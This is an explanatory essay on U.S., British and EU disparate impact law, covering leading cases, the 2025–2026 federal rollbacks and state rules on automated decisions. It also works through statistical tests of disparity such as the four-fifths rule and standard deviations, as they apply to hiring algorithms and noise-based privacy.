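# Disparate Impact Law Applied to Algorithms and Noise-Based Privacy

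## What disparate impact means and how a claim is decided

Disparate impact is a rule of discrimination law under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects. A claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group more than others and whoever uses it cannot justify it. A protected group is people who share a trait, such as race or sex, that a discrimination statute names. The U.S. Supreme Court announced the rule in 1971 in a case about jobs at a power station, and Congress added it to the employment statute in 1991. European and British courts apply a similar rule called indirect discrimination.

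Two newer practices, algorithmic decision systems and noise-based privacy, raise the question of how far the rule applies. An algorithmic decision system is software, often a statistical model fitted to past records, that makes or shapes decisions about people, for instance by scoring job applicants. Noise-based privacy protects individuals by adding random error to data, published statistics or model training. Its best-known form, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much one person's data can change any output.

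A disparate impact claim normally starts from a difference between groups in selection rate, the share of applicants who get the favourable outcome. Many technical papers on these subjects instead use "disparate impact" for an accuracy gap, a difference between groups in how often a model or a statistic is wrong. A model can have a large accuracy gap even when selection rates are equal. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and that half of each group could do it well. A model picks exactly the 50 capable men, but among the women it picks 40 who are capable and 10 who are not. It selects half of each group, yet it errs on no men and on 20 women, the 10 it wrongly picked and the 10 capable women it passed over.

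### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until the mid-1960s, Duke Power segregated workers by race at its Dan River Steam Station in Eden, North Carolina. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Griswold, Leonard and colleagues, 1970) reports that Black employees worked only in the Labor Department, where the best jobs paid less than the worst jobs in the four all-white operating departments. In the mid-1950s, the company began requiring a high school diploma to enter any department other than Labor. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor, it extended the diploma rule to transfers out of that department.

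In July 1965 Duke Power added two commercial aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in any department other than Labor. The Wonderlic tested general intelligence, and the Bennett tested mechanical comprehension. From September, existing employees without a diploma could transfer by passing both. The company set the pass marks at the national medians for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed the tests that were supposed to substitute for a diploma.

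Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute against employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, took effect on 2 July 1965. Duke Power introduced its tests the same day, as Garrow (2014) recounts in *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co*. Thirteen Black labourers complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency created by Title VII, and sued in October 1966. They lost at trial. In 1970 a divided appeals court gave relief to six of them but upheld the diploma rule and the tests because it found no racial purpose behind either. Judge Simon Sobeloff dissented on that point. He applied a test of business necessity, under which an employer had to drop a requirement that kept Black workers out unless the job called for it.

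In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Sobeloff without dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote the opinion, though he had opposed hearing the case and had called it "difficult and close" in the Justices' private conference. He read Title VII to cover practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation".

Justice John Paul Stevens repeated the evidence of unequal effect in his 1989 dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. According to the state census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men, so Black men met the diploma requirement at about a third of the white rate. In a separate EEOC case, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, so the Black pass rate was about a tenth of the white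 rate. Neither comparison described Duke Power's own applicants, but the Court in the Duke Power case accepted both as a fair guide to what the requirements would do.

Duke Power had very little to justify the requirements, which it had adopted without studying whether they predicted good work. A vice president testified only that the company expected them to improve the general quality of the workforce. Employees who had neither a diploma nor a test score continued to perform well and make progress in the departments that now required them. The company also relied on a provision of Title VII that protects professionally developed ability tests unless they are "designed, intended or used" to discriminate. The Court deferred to the EEOC's view that the provision protects only job-related tests.

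Burger did not dispute the finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate, and he noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish high school. But he wrote that good intent does not redeem tests that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. The opinion also said that Congress had not promised anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that an employer could keep any test that reasonably measured job performance.

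### Why the Constitution requires intent

Disparate treatment, the older and more familiar kind of claim, is discrimination by intent or by openly using a protected trait. Duke Power's original policy of keeping Black workers in the Labor Department was a clear example. The claimant must prove motive, directly or by inference, and loses if the court is left unsure. The employer only has to offer a legitimate reason for what it did.

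In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), five years after *Griggs*, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection works like disparate treatment law or disparate impact law. The case concerned "Test 21", a civil service exam in vocabulary, reading and comprehension. Recruits to the District of Columbia police had to score at least 40 out of 80, and Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. Title VII did not yet cover federal employees when the suit began, so the rejected applicants relied on the Constitution. The appeals court applied the *Griggs* standard anyway and ruled for them.

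The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, first noted that the Court had looked for a discriminatory purpose in earlier cases about juries, voting districts and schools. He then reasoned that a white applicant who failed Test 21 had no equal protection claim, and he could not see how a Black applicant with the same score gained one because other Black applicants had failed too. That argument assumes that equal protection belongs to people as individuals, which is close to the point in dispute.

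White's concern about consequences is harder to dismiss. Taxes, welfare rules, licence fees and bridge tolls tend to burden poorer people more, and so burden the average Black citizen more than the average affluent white one. If unequal effect alone triggered strict review, judges would have to demand a compelling justification for many ordinary government measures. White concluded that extending strict review in this way "should await legislative prescription".

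Unequal effect still matters under the Constitution because a court may infer discriminatory purpose from it. When officials have kept every Black citizen off a jury list, that inference is almost unavoidable. But a claimant who can show only an unequal effect needs a statute that allows the claim.

### The three steps

A disparate impact claim under Title VII has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the two sides at each step. The order comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), another case about employment tests, and Congress kept it in the current statute, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k).

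The claimant must first make a prima facie case, the showing that requires the defendant to answer. In a testing case, the claimant must prove that the test selects people in a racial pattern significantly different from that of the applicant pool. Enforcement agencies use the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, as a rough guide to how large a difference matters. If the claimant fails at this step, the employer does not have to defend the practice, even if it serves no purpose.

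The employer must then prove business necessity, which Duke Power failed to do. The statute requires the employer to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", wording the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

After rejecting the constitutional claim in *Davis*, the majority, led by White, also held that the District of Columbia police's use of Test 21 met standards similar to those of Title VII, because a validation study had found that scores correlated with success in the 17-week training course. Nobody had shown that scores correlated with success as a police officer. Whether a test meets the standard can therefore depend a good deal on which outcome the employer chooses to predict.

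An employer that proves necessity can still lose if the claimant identifies a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity, and shows that the employer refuses to adopt it. For example, a plant's written mechanical test might predict good work. The claimants would still win if they showed that a short trial on the machines predicts good work equally well, that more Black applicants pass the trial, and that the plant refuses to switch to it.

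### Wards Cove and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

For two years, the burdens of proof were different under *Wards Cove*. The defendants ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery lines, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere in the plants. The two groups had separate dormitories and mess halls. The cannery workers attributed the disparity to nepotism, a preference for rehiring past employees and separate hiring channels, among other things. Their statistics compared the racial makeup of the cannery jobs with that of the better-paid jobs.

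Five Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court thought the people hired for the better jobs should be compared with those qualified and available for them, not with the line workers. At one cannery, 52% of the line workers were nonwhite, compared with about 15 to 17% of new hires for medical and office jobs. If nonwhite people made up an even smaller share of the qualified applicants for those jobs, the hiring had no disparate impact.

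The majority then made every step harder for claimants. They had to identify the particular practice at fault and show its specific effect. The employer only had to produce evidence of a legitimate business reason for the practice, which the claimant then had to disprove. The practice did not have to be "essential" to the business. Any alternative had to be "equally effective", taking its cost into account.

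A fear of quotas lay behind all this. If any racial imbalance could force an employer into an expensive defence, hiring by quota would be the cheaper option. That fear has some merit when claimants may use a loose comparison. It has much less once they have tied the gap to a specific practice, because the employer can then drop or defend that practice without resorting to quotas.

Stevens answered by comparing disparate impact claims to ordinary civil cases, in which a defendant who has caused harm and pleads an excuse must prove the excuse. He considered business necessity an excuse of that kind. In disparate treatment cases, the burden of proof stays with the claimant because without intent no discrimination has occurred. Stevens saw no reason to apply that rule to claims in which intent "plays no role".

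Congress largely sided with the dissenters in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Garrow writes that the Act reversed the effect of *Wards Cove* and codified the *Griggs* standard, so the employer must again prove necessity, not merely assert it. Claimants must still identify a particular practice, as *Wards Cove* required, but they may challenge a whole decision process if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. On alternatives, Congress told courts to apply the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, which left them to work out how good an alternative has to be. Congress also did not define "business necessity".

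The new text also made it unclear who can sue. In *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men*, Didech concedes that the text's plain meaning protects members of every group but argues that courts should not extend disparate impact theory to white men.

### Two accounts of what the rule is for

Lawyers have never settled why unequal effects should matter, and there are two main answers.

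On one account, the rule exists to expose hidden intent. Few employers after 1965 would admit to excluding Black workers, but they could use a test to exclude them without saying so. The facts of *Griggs* fit this account well. Garrow quotes critics who thought the company's history and the date of its tests were so suspicious that the case was really about pretext, which made it a poor basis for a rule binding every employer. The Court also used the word "pretext" in *Albemarle*, where it treated the existence of a better alternative as evidence that the employer was using its tests to hide discrimination.

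On the rival account, the rule prohibits needless barriers, whatever anyone intended. In *Griggs*, Burger wrote of removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". The idea has roots in voting cases. In 1963 Judge John Minor Wisdom struck down a new, harder registration test in Louisiana. Officials had long registered white voters on lax terms while shutting Black voters out, so a strict test for all new applicants, even one applied fairly, would have preserved white voters' advantage. Wisdom applied the idea to employment law in 1969, and Sobeloff and then Burger adopted it.

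The barrier account fits the statute better. An employer that cannot prove necessity loses even if the court is certain it acted in good faith, which would make little sense if the test were meant to detect bad faith. The barrier account can also explain the last step of the test, since a practice is hardly necessary when a less harmful one would work as well. But the pretext language, which the *Wards Cove* majority repeated, supports the hidden-intent account, which also fits the constitutional rule in *Davis* more closely.

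The choice between the two accounts matters most when the defendant's good faith is not in doubt. Suppose an agency adds random error to its figures to protect privacy, and the error does more damage to the figures for small minorities. The agency probably has no concealed motive, so a claim looks weak from the start on the hidden-intent account. On the barrier account, the agency would still have to justify the noise if a statute covers the practice and the claimant can show the unequal effect.

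## Which laws allow a claim without proof of intent

American discrimination statutes differ on whether a claimant can win by showing discriminatory effects without proving intent. Title VII expressly allows these disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court read them into the laws on housing and on age discrimination at work, neither of which mentions disparate impact. For programmes that receive federal money, only agency regulations allowed such claims. Lawyers still dispute whether the credit statute allows them.

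These differences determine how much a president can undo without Congress. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the order told every agency to give such cases low priority and told the Attorney General to start repealing regulations. An agency can drop its own cases and repeal its own regulations, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop private claimants from suing under one.

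| Field | Do effects alone suffice? | Federal agencies in 2026 | Private claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes, by statute | EEOC no longer pursues these claims | Can sue |
| Age at work | Yes, but the employer's defence is easier | June 2026 Justice Department opinion leaves age law aside | Employees can sue; two appeals courts bar job applicants |
| Housing | Yes, by Supreme Court ruling | HUD has proposed repealing its rule | Can sue |
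| Credit | Disputed | CFPB rule rejects such claims | Can try; no appeals court has squarely ruled |
| Federally funded programmes | No; regulations once went further | Most of the main agencies have repealed those regulations | Cannot sue over effects |
| Voting districts | No, since April 2026 | Same standard as private claimants | Must support a strong inference of intent |

### Employment

The legal basis for effects claims is strongest under Title VII, because Congress wrote the three-step test into the statute. Workers can sue, but they must first file a charge with the EEOC and normally wait for a right-to-sue notice.

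In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact and to issue right-to-sue notices. The workers could still sue, but without the agency's help. That help matters a good deal when software made the decision, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates, whereas a rejected applicant usually sees only their own result until a lawsuit is under way.

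On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It does not amend Title VII, and private claimants can still sue, as National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains.

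The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed claims under the Act without proof of intent, but they are harder to win. The employer only has to show that its practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age, even if another practice would have harmed older workers less. The federal appeals courts based in Atlanta and Chicago have held that only existing employees can bring these claims. In the states those courts cover, an older applicant rejected by a screening model would have to prove intent or rely on state law.

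### Housing

The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit argued that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Act allows disparate impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* attributes the ruling to the Act's language and purpose, the Court's reading of similar statutes, and Congress's acceptance of the same holding by every federal appeals court that had considered the question. The Court found language that refers to the consequences of an action, and not only to the actor's state of mind, in the Act's ban on making a home "unavailable" because of race.

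The majority also limited these claims. A claimant must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and the defendant must be allowed to explain the valid interest the policy serves. The Court warned that liability based on a statistical gap alone could push defendants towards racial quotas and would raise serious constitutional questions.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had written the claim, including its shifting burdens of proof, into a regulation in 2013. In January 2026 it proposed to delete the regulation. NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* reports that HUD's reason was to leave the matter to the courts. The repeal was still a proposal when HUD (2026) added further changes on 10 August. Even a final repeal would leave *Inclusive Communities* in place, and tenants, buyers and borrowers can sue without going through HUD. But courts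 would lose an agreed set of steps for deciding the claim, which could matter in close cases.

### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in consumer and business lending. From 1977, its implementing rules, Regulation B, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes those rules, proposed removing the test in November 2025 and finalized the rule with few changes on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, and Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply.

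Lenders can still face claims over neutral criteria that stand in for a protected trait, but only if they designed or applied those criteria to advantage or disadvantage people based on that trait. Under the new rule, a claim over a model that uses postcodes, for instance, would succeed only with proof of that purpose.

Private borrowers can still argue that the statute itself allows effects claims. No federal appeals court appears to have squarely decided the question, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), although one assumed in 2005 that such claims exist. The textual argument is difficult for borrowers because the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits and has no phrase about consequences like the one in the Fair Housing Act. NCLC replies that *Griggs* treated similar language favourably, but *Griggs* interpreted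 a clause of Title VII that also covers practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status. NCLC has better evidence in the committee reports of the 1970s, which show that Congress had *Griggs* in mind, and in the fifty years during which regulators read the Act to allow effects claims. The weight of that evidence will depend on how strictly a court keeps to the text.

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB over the rule in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

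Mortgage lenders gain little from the change, because the Fair Housing Act still applies to loans secured on a home. The change matters more for credit cards, car loans and unsecured lending. Venable expects some lenders in those markets to try new variables and machine learning models more freely, and some to test less for disparities to avoid creating evidence against themselves. If lenders test less, borrowers will find it harder to bring the claims that remain.

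### Federally funded programmes

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, including most hospitals, universities and state agencies. The statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, but for decades agency regulations also barred recipients from running programmes in ways that had a discriminatory effect.

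In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving licence exam only in English. The Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the effects regulations. Only the agencies that wrote the regulations can enforce them, so once an agency repeals its regulation, nobody can bring a claim under it.

The Justice Department repealed its version on 10 December 2025. It took no public comments, relying on an exception for rules about grants and similar matters. Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor followed between May and July 2026, and Commerce has done the same. The Department of Transportation (2026) listed the statute's original meaning, constitutional concerns and compliance costs among its reasons. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that Health and Human Services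 repealed its version on 24 July, effective immediately and also without public comment. HUD proposed in August to remove its version too.

A later administration could try to restore the regulations, but it would probably have more trouble defending them in court than the administration that first wrote them. HUD points out that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and *Sandoval* described Title VI as permitting "the very behavior that the regulations forbid".

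Unequal outcomes can still be used as evidence of intentional discrimination under Title VI. The Labor Department's new rule still expects recipients of federal funds to have racial and ethnic data, and allows that data to help prove intent. The other agencies used the same language about proof, according to National Law Review. A hospital whose triage software sends fewer Black patients to a specialist may therefore still have to explain the gap, though the gap alone is no longer a violation.

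### Voting

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits voting practices that result in the denial or abridgement of the right to vote because of race. Congress chose the word "results" in 1982 so that claimants would not need to prove intent. Most cases have concerned district maps. From 1986, claimants had to show that a minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted together, and that white voters usually defeated its candidates by voting as a bloc. They then had to show that, considering all the circumstances, the political process was not equally open to the group's members.

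In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court made that claim much harder. Louisiana had drawn one majority-Black district out of six after the 2020 census, then added a second after civil rights groups sued. Other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination, and on 29 April 2026 they won. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), a state now violates section 2 only if the evidence supports "a strong inference" that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned for the majority that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination in voting, so a law enforcing the amendment must also focus on intent.

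Claimants must now offer an alternative map that is drawn without using race and meets the state's legitimate aims, which can include protecting incumbents and giving one party an advantage. They must also show that racial bloc voting is not simply party voting. Few claimants are likely to be able to show this where most Black voters support one party and most white voters support the other.

The majority said that section 2 still does not require a finding of intent. In its example, a state's own redistricting software produces maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects them without a valid reason. A court could then infer a racial motive without determining what individual legislators thought. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proof of a racial motive will be "nearly impossible" to find when a state can say it was pursuing party advantage. According to JURIST's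 *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling, raises bar for voting rights* (2026), she accused the majority of effectively returning section 2 to its state before 1982.

The right to sue under section 2 has also been disputed. Private voters brought most of the cases for decades, but in 2023 the federal appeals court based in St. Louis held that only the Attorney General can enforce the section.

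### The constitutional objection

The Justice Department used voting law as a model for employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, an employer that fears lawsuits has a reason to watch its racial totals and adjust them. New Haven's fire department did so in the dispute behind *Ricci*, when it discarded a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so. On this argument, the government is responsible for the race-based decisions that liability for effects alone provokes.

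The Office read Title VII's disparate impact provision narrowly rather than concluding that it must be struck down. It relied on the principle that courts should, where they fairly can, read a statute to avoid a constitutional problem. On its reading, disparate impact only helps to detect practices that probably reflect discriminatory intent, which turns the hidden-intent account of *Griggs* into a legal limit on disparate impact claims.

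An employer would then have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and school graduation requirements are job-related. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice, not an outside factor, caused the disparity, and that an alternative works equally well at no greater cost. They would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

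The Office also rejected the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 and employers have long used to check their tests. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study meant to show that test scores predict job performance. Its objection to this burden has some merit, particularly for small employers, whether or not its constitutional argument is right.

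*Griggs* itself is the most direct reply, because Duke Power lost over the kinds of requirement the Office would now presume lawful. The Office answers that the company's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the ruling did not rest on a finding of intent.

The 1991 Act is also hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour, because it makes the employer "demonstrate" both job-relatedness and business necessity. The Act does not require an alternative to be "equally effective" either. The Office of Legal Counsel added those words in square brackets when it quoted the provision. The Office can cite a 1988 opinion that required equal effectiveness and considered cost, and Congress told courts to use the law as it stood before *Wards Cove*. But only four Justices joined that part of the 1988 opinion, so it did not clearly settle the law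 Congress preserved.

*Callais* does not automatically apply to employment either. The decision depended on what Congress may do to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment. Congress applied Title VII to private employers mainly under its power over interstate commerce, which has no similar focus on intent.

The incentive argument is harder to answer. Under *Ricci*, employers must already show a strong basis in evidence that they would be liable before they take race-based action to avoid a claim. The Office replies that New Haven acted without such a basis, so the fear of liability can distort decisions even when no liability exists. This is a fair point about cautious employers, but it supports clear limits on the claim more than it supports requiring a finding of likely intent, which Congress did not enact.

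The Office also argued that white men can bring these claims, a position Didech opposed. It reasoned that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally, relying on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused to put an extra burden on majority-group claimants. *Ames* concerned disparate treatment, so extending it to disparate impact is an inference, though the statute's wording supports it.

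No court has to follow the opinion. Crowell & Moring nevertheless expects future challenges to disparate impact liability to use its arguments.

### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County*. A parents' group alleges that school officials in the Maryland county changed admissions to selective programmes in order to reduce the share of Asian American students. This is an equal protection claim, so the group must prove intent. The Court will consider how claimants can prove intent when a policy looks neutral, and what baseline courts should use to decide whether the policy harmed a group. It will not directly decide whether disparate impact liability is constitutional.

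An earlier case from Virginia shows why the baseline matters. After a selective high school in Fairfax County changed its admissions policy, Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to about 54%, which was still above their share of applicants, about 49%. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers both Virginia and Maryland compared them with other applicants under the new policy, rather than with their results under the old one, and found no unequal harm. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2024, over a dissent by Justice Alito.

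A ruling for the parents could make it riskier for a public body to redesign a neutral procedure because of its racial results. That could include retraining a model to narrow a gap in selection rates, if a court found that the body did so to reduce one group's share.

### State rules on automated decisions

States have their own discrimination statutes, which federal agencies cannot repeal, but Executive Order 14281 asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, according to NFHA (2026). The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

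California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They prohibit systems that discriminate, whether by design or in effect, and require employers to keep related records for four years. Evidence of whether an employer tested for bias can count for or against it. This gives California employers a reason to test, while the federal changes may lead some lenders to stop testing.

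In December 2025, New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules under its Law Against Discrimination that cover employment, housing and lending, among other fields, and directly address automated tools. An Illinois amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 prohibits employers from using artificial intelligence (AI) that "has the effect" of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions.

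A 2024 Colorado statute required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differential impact. Only the state attorney general, not private claimants, could enforce it. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked for revisions, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text therefore may not reflect companies' current obligations.

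### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

European law commonly defines discrimination to include unequal effects. Under the EU's 2000 directive on race, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The directive covers employment, education, social protection, and goods and services including housing. EU protection against discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation is narrower, applying mainly to work.

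Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses nearly the same definition, and the defendant must show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Courts ask whether the practice serves the aim, whether something less harmful would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the disadvantage. This test is harder on defendants than Title VII because they must address less harmful alternatives as part of their own justification, whereas an American claimant must prove that one exists. A British court can also reject a practice that works if its harm is out of proportion to its benefit.

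In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court settled how much a claimant has to explain. Home Office staff had to pass a Core Skills Assessment to be promoted to certain grades. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and the pass rate for candidates aged 35 or over was about 37% of the rate for younger candidates. Nobody could explain the differences. The Court of Appeal had held that the claimants had to identify the reason for the disadvantage and show that it had affected each of them.

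The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that the legislation requires a link between the practice and the disadvantage, but no explanation of why the link exists. Statistics can prove the link. An employer can still defeat an individual claim by justifying the test or by showing that the claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. The ruling is especially useful to people rejected by an opaque model, since they may be able to prove that its scores disadvantage their group before anyone can explain how it produced them.

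## How a disparity is measured

A claimant who relies on statistics, as the staff in *Essop* did, has to show that the gap between groups is large enough to matter. American law judges this in two ways. The four-fifths rule measures the size of the gap as a ratio of selection rates. Tests of statistical significance measure how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same employer, especially when the number of applicants is very small or very large.

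### The four-fifths rule

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disparity the employer has to justify. The calculation is a single division:

ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

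Suppose a company hires 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 44 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, and their ratio is 0.73, which is below 0.8.

The company's disparity looks smaller when measured by rejections instead of hires. It rejected 70% of group A and 78% of group B, so group B's rejection rate was only 1.11 times as high. With a lenient screen, counting rejections makes the disparity look larger. If 99% of one group and 97% of another pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, well above four-fifths, yet the second group fails three times as often. The four-fifths rule always compares selection rates, while the fourfold gap on Test 21 in *Davis* was a ratio of failure rates.

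The Guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a critical review, calls the rule arbitrary and states that this part of the Guidelines does not discuss significance testing. The claim about significance testing is overstated, but the Guidelines leave employers to decide which test to use and what counts as practical significance.

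Courts don't have to follow the four-fifths rule, because under Title VII the EEOC can make binding rules only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Employers can use the rule mainly to judge when an agency is likely to investigate.

### Standard deviations

The measure courts prefer came from a case about juries. Rodrigo Partida challenged his Texas conviction by arguing that Hidalgo County kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 39% of the people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years (339 of 870).

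In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared that shortfall with the standard deviation, which measures how much the count would vary if the selection were random:

standard deviations = (expected number − actual number) ÷ √[n × s × (1 − s)]

Here n is the number of people selected and s is the group's share of the pool. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall of 349 was about 29 standard deviations. The Court ruled for Partida and wrote that in large samples a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

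The choice between two and three standard deviations did not affect the outcome of that case, but it can matter a good deal in others. Chance produces a gap of at least two standard deviations, in either direction, about once in 22 times, and a gap of at least three about once in 370.

A later jury case, *Boykins v. Maggio*, shows how strongly the result depends on sample size. Random selection would have put about 93 Black people among the 670 summoned for jury service, but there were 79. It would have put 27 among the 192 who served, but there were 17. The shortfall was proportionally more than twice as large among those who served, but it was only about two standard deviations, compared with 1.56 among those summoned.

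When a claimant has figures for two groups of applicants, the usual formula compares their selection rates directly:

z = (a − b) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n)]

Here, a and b are the two groups' selection rates, p is the rate among all applicants, and m and n are the numbers of applicants in each group. The result, z, is again a number of standard deviations. In the hiring example, p is 344 out of 1,200, or about 0.287, and z is 0.08 ÷ 0.035, or about 2.28.

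The jury formula gives a lower figure for the same hires. Group B supplied a sixth of the applicants, so it could expect about 57 of the 344 jobs. It got 44, a shortfall of 1.93 standard deviations. The figure is lower because the formula assumes a pool so large that each selection barely changes it, whereas this company hired more than a quarter of its applicants. Correcting for the limited pool raises the figure to 2.28. An expert who forgot this correction could leave a claimant just below the threshold. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, add that even well-regarded tests occasionally give conflicting results, and that the judge must then choose between them on the facts.

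### When the two measures disagree

| Group A hired | Group B hired | Ratio | z | How often chance alone gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 44 of 200 | 0.73 | 2.28 | About 2% of the time |
| 300 of 1,000 | 11 of 50 | 0.73 | 1.21 | About 23% of the time |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,800 of 10,000 | 0.93 | 3.1 | About 0.2% of the time |

With 44 hires from 200 applicants, both measures indicate a disparity. The figures would normally support a prima facie case, though a court that wanted a disparity closer to three standard deviations might ask for more evidence.

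With 11 hires from 50, the ratio is the same but the evidence is much weaker. One more hire from group B would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8 and satisfy the rule. An agency could apply the exception for small numbers, and a court would probably want more evidence than these figures. The applicants' best option is to gather more data. If the company used the same practice for four years with the same results each year, z for the combined figures would double to about 2.4.

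With 10,000 applicants in each group, chance is a poor explanation for a gap of only two percentage points. The company passes the four-fifths rule, but a court that relies on statistical significance could still find a prima facie case, though one that also requires practical importance might not. I don't think the gap is trivial, because group B would have received 200 more jobs at group A's rate.

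Software makes large samples more common, because one model can score applicants for many employers or vacancies. With enough applicants, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Many models also give the same application the same score every time, so chance affects who happens to apply rather than the decision itself.

### Choosing the comparison pool

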